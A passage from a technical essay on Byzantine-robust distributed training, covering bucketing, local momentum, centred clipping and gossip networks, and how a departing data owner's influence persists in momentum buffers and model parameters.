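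Grouping, which Karimireddy and colleagues call bucketing, averages random sets of updates before applying the rule. The group averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, but one hostile member compromises its whole group. If one of ten institutions is hostile, grouping in pairs raises the compromised share of the rule's inputs from 10% to 20%, and groups of five raise it to 50%, where no rule can work. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing may not reduce heterogeneity in the worst case. It proposes mixing each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately in its experiments.

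#### Averaging each worker's updates over time

An attacker can hide in gradient noise by sending the honest average plus the same small push in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that any rule that ignores past rounds leaves an error of at least order δσ²/μ, even when all honest workers have the same data.

Their remedy is local momentum. Each worker sends m_i ← βm_i + (1 − β)g_i in place of its latest gradient g_i, and the server applies its robust rule to these averages. Honest noise mostly cancels over time, while the constant push does not. Suppose the push is half the standard deviation of the noise, too small to detect in a single round. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the noise in m_i falls to 23% of its original value, and the push is 2.2 times that. With β = 0.99, the push is 7 times the remaining standard deviation. Server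 momentum can't do this, because its buffer combines all the workers' updates. Long rounds of local steps may provide some of this benefit, since consistent movement grows faster than noise.

The method relies on the set of hostile workers staying the same throughout. If attackers could take over different identities each round, no algorithm could avoid the error of order δσ²/μ. A consortium of registered institutions meets this condition more easily than an open network.

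For different data, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the average squared gradient after T steps by

cδζ² + σ√((LD/T)(cδ + 1/n)) + LD/T

up to a constant factor, where c depends on the aggregation rule, L is the smoothness constant and D is the initial gap in loss. Momentum removes the effect of noise, so the last two terms vanish as T grows. The first remains, and it matches the unavoidable error. Averaging over time shows more clearly that the tenth hospital is different, but it can't show whether it is hostile.

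They prove one exception. If the workers' gradients agree more and more closely as the overall gradient shrinks, training can reach the exact optimum despite the attackers. This requires the owners to share a minimum and allows only a small disagreement between gradients. For centred clipping, the constant c in their earlier proof is 4,000, so with 10% hostile workers, the result holds only if the honest gradients differ from their average by less than 1% of its length. They did not try to make the constant small, but owners whose records contradict one another would not meet even a much looser condition.

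In centred clipping, the server limits how far each worker's message can be from the previous round's result, then averages the messages. With n workers, no worker can then move the result by more than 1/n of the limit. Unlike the median, centred clipping needs only a sum, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. But each owner would then have to apply the limit to its own update before masking it, and the server would need a way to check that the owner had done so. Centred clipping also seems safer than the median for text, because occasional very large gradients are common in language tasks, and medians ignore them.

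Gossip networks face the same problem but have no server to apply the defence. In Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, the honest workers must form a connected network of their own, or they cannot agree on a model. Attacks also widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This increase depends on how much the owners' data differ and doesn't shrink when each owner has more data.

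### When an owner leaves

After an owner leaves, its last pseudo-gradient stays in the server's momentum buffer with weight β^t after t rounds. With β = 0.9, the weight is 35% after 10 rounds, 10% after 22 and 1% after 44. If the owner had sent the same update for many rounds before leaving, then under DiLoCo's settings the buffer would still move the model about as far as eight more rounds of the owner's participation, or about 4,000 local steps at 500 per round.

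The server can't subtract one owner's part from a shared momentum buffer unless it has kept a record of that part. It could reset the buffer to zero, but the buffer would then take 22 rounds to return to 90% of its former size. A neater solution is for each owner to hold its own outer buffer, so that an owner that leaves takes its momentum with it. Sarfi and colleagues found that these private buffers, averaged exactly, are equivalent to a global one.

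Methods that store gradients are riskier because the stored vectors don't decay. If owner 2 leaves and the server keeps that owner's last gradient in ACE, or its control variate in SCAFFOLD, the model stays at −0.5, where it would be if owner 2 were still present. The model can move to owner 1's minimum at 1 only after the server deletes the stored vector.

Temporary absences raise a similar problem if the other workers keep training without the missing one, as in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. If each worker's data had a separate owner, a week's outage would mean a week of training on a different objective. Owners who take turns participating can also make the model cycle, and momentum reduces this cycling but does not remove it.

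A departed owner's influence on the model's parameters fades only where the remaining owners' data produce gradients that counteract it, so it does not follow β^t. With one parameter, ten local steps at a rate of 0.1 leave only 35% of the distance to owner 1's minimum, so owner 2's influence nearly disappears within a few rounds. But if a parameter affects only owner 2's loss, owner 1's gradient for it is zero, and it keeps the value owner 2 left. A language model probably has parameters of both kinds. Training on the remaining text would quickly change its predictions for common words, but the model might retain a drug name that appeared only in the departed owner's files.

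Withdrawing data completely therefore means retraining from a checkpoint saved before the owner joined, unless the model was built for removal, as FlexOlmo was. Differential privacy for single records limits what any one record could have contributed, but a whole archive can still have a large influence on the model. The later an owner joins, the less training must be repeated to remove its data. Removing an owner present from the first round means repeating the whole run, but one that joined for the last tenth can be removed by repeating only that tenth.
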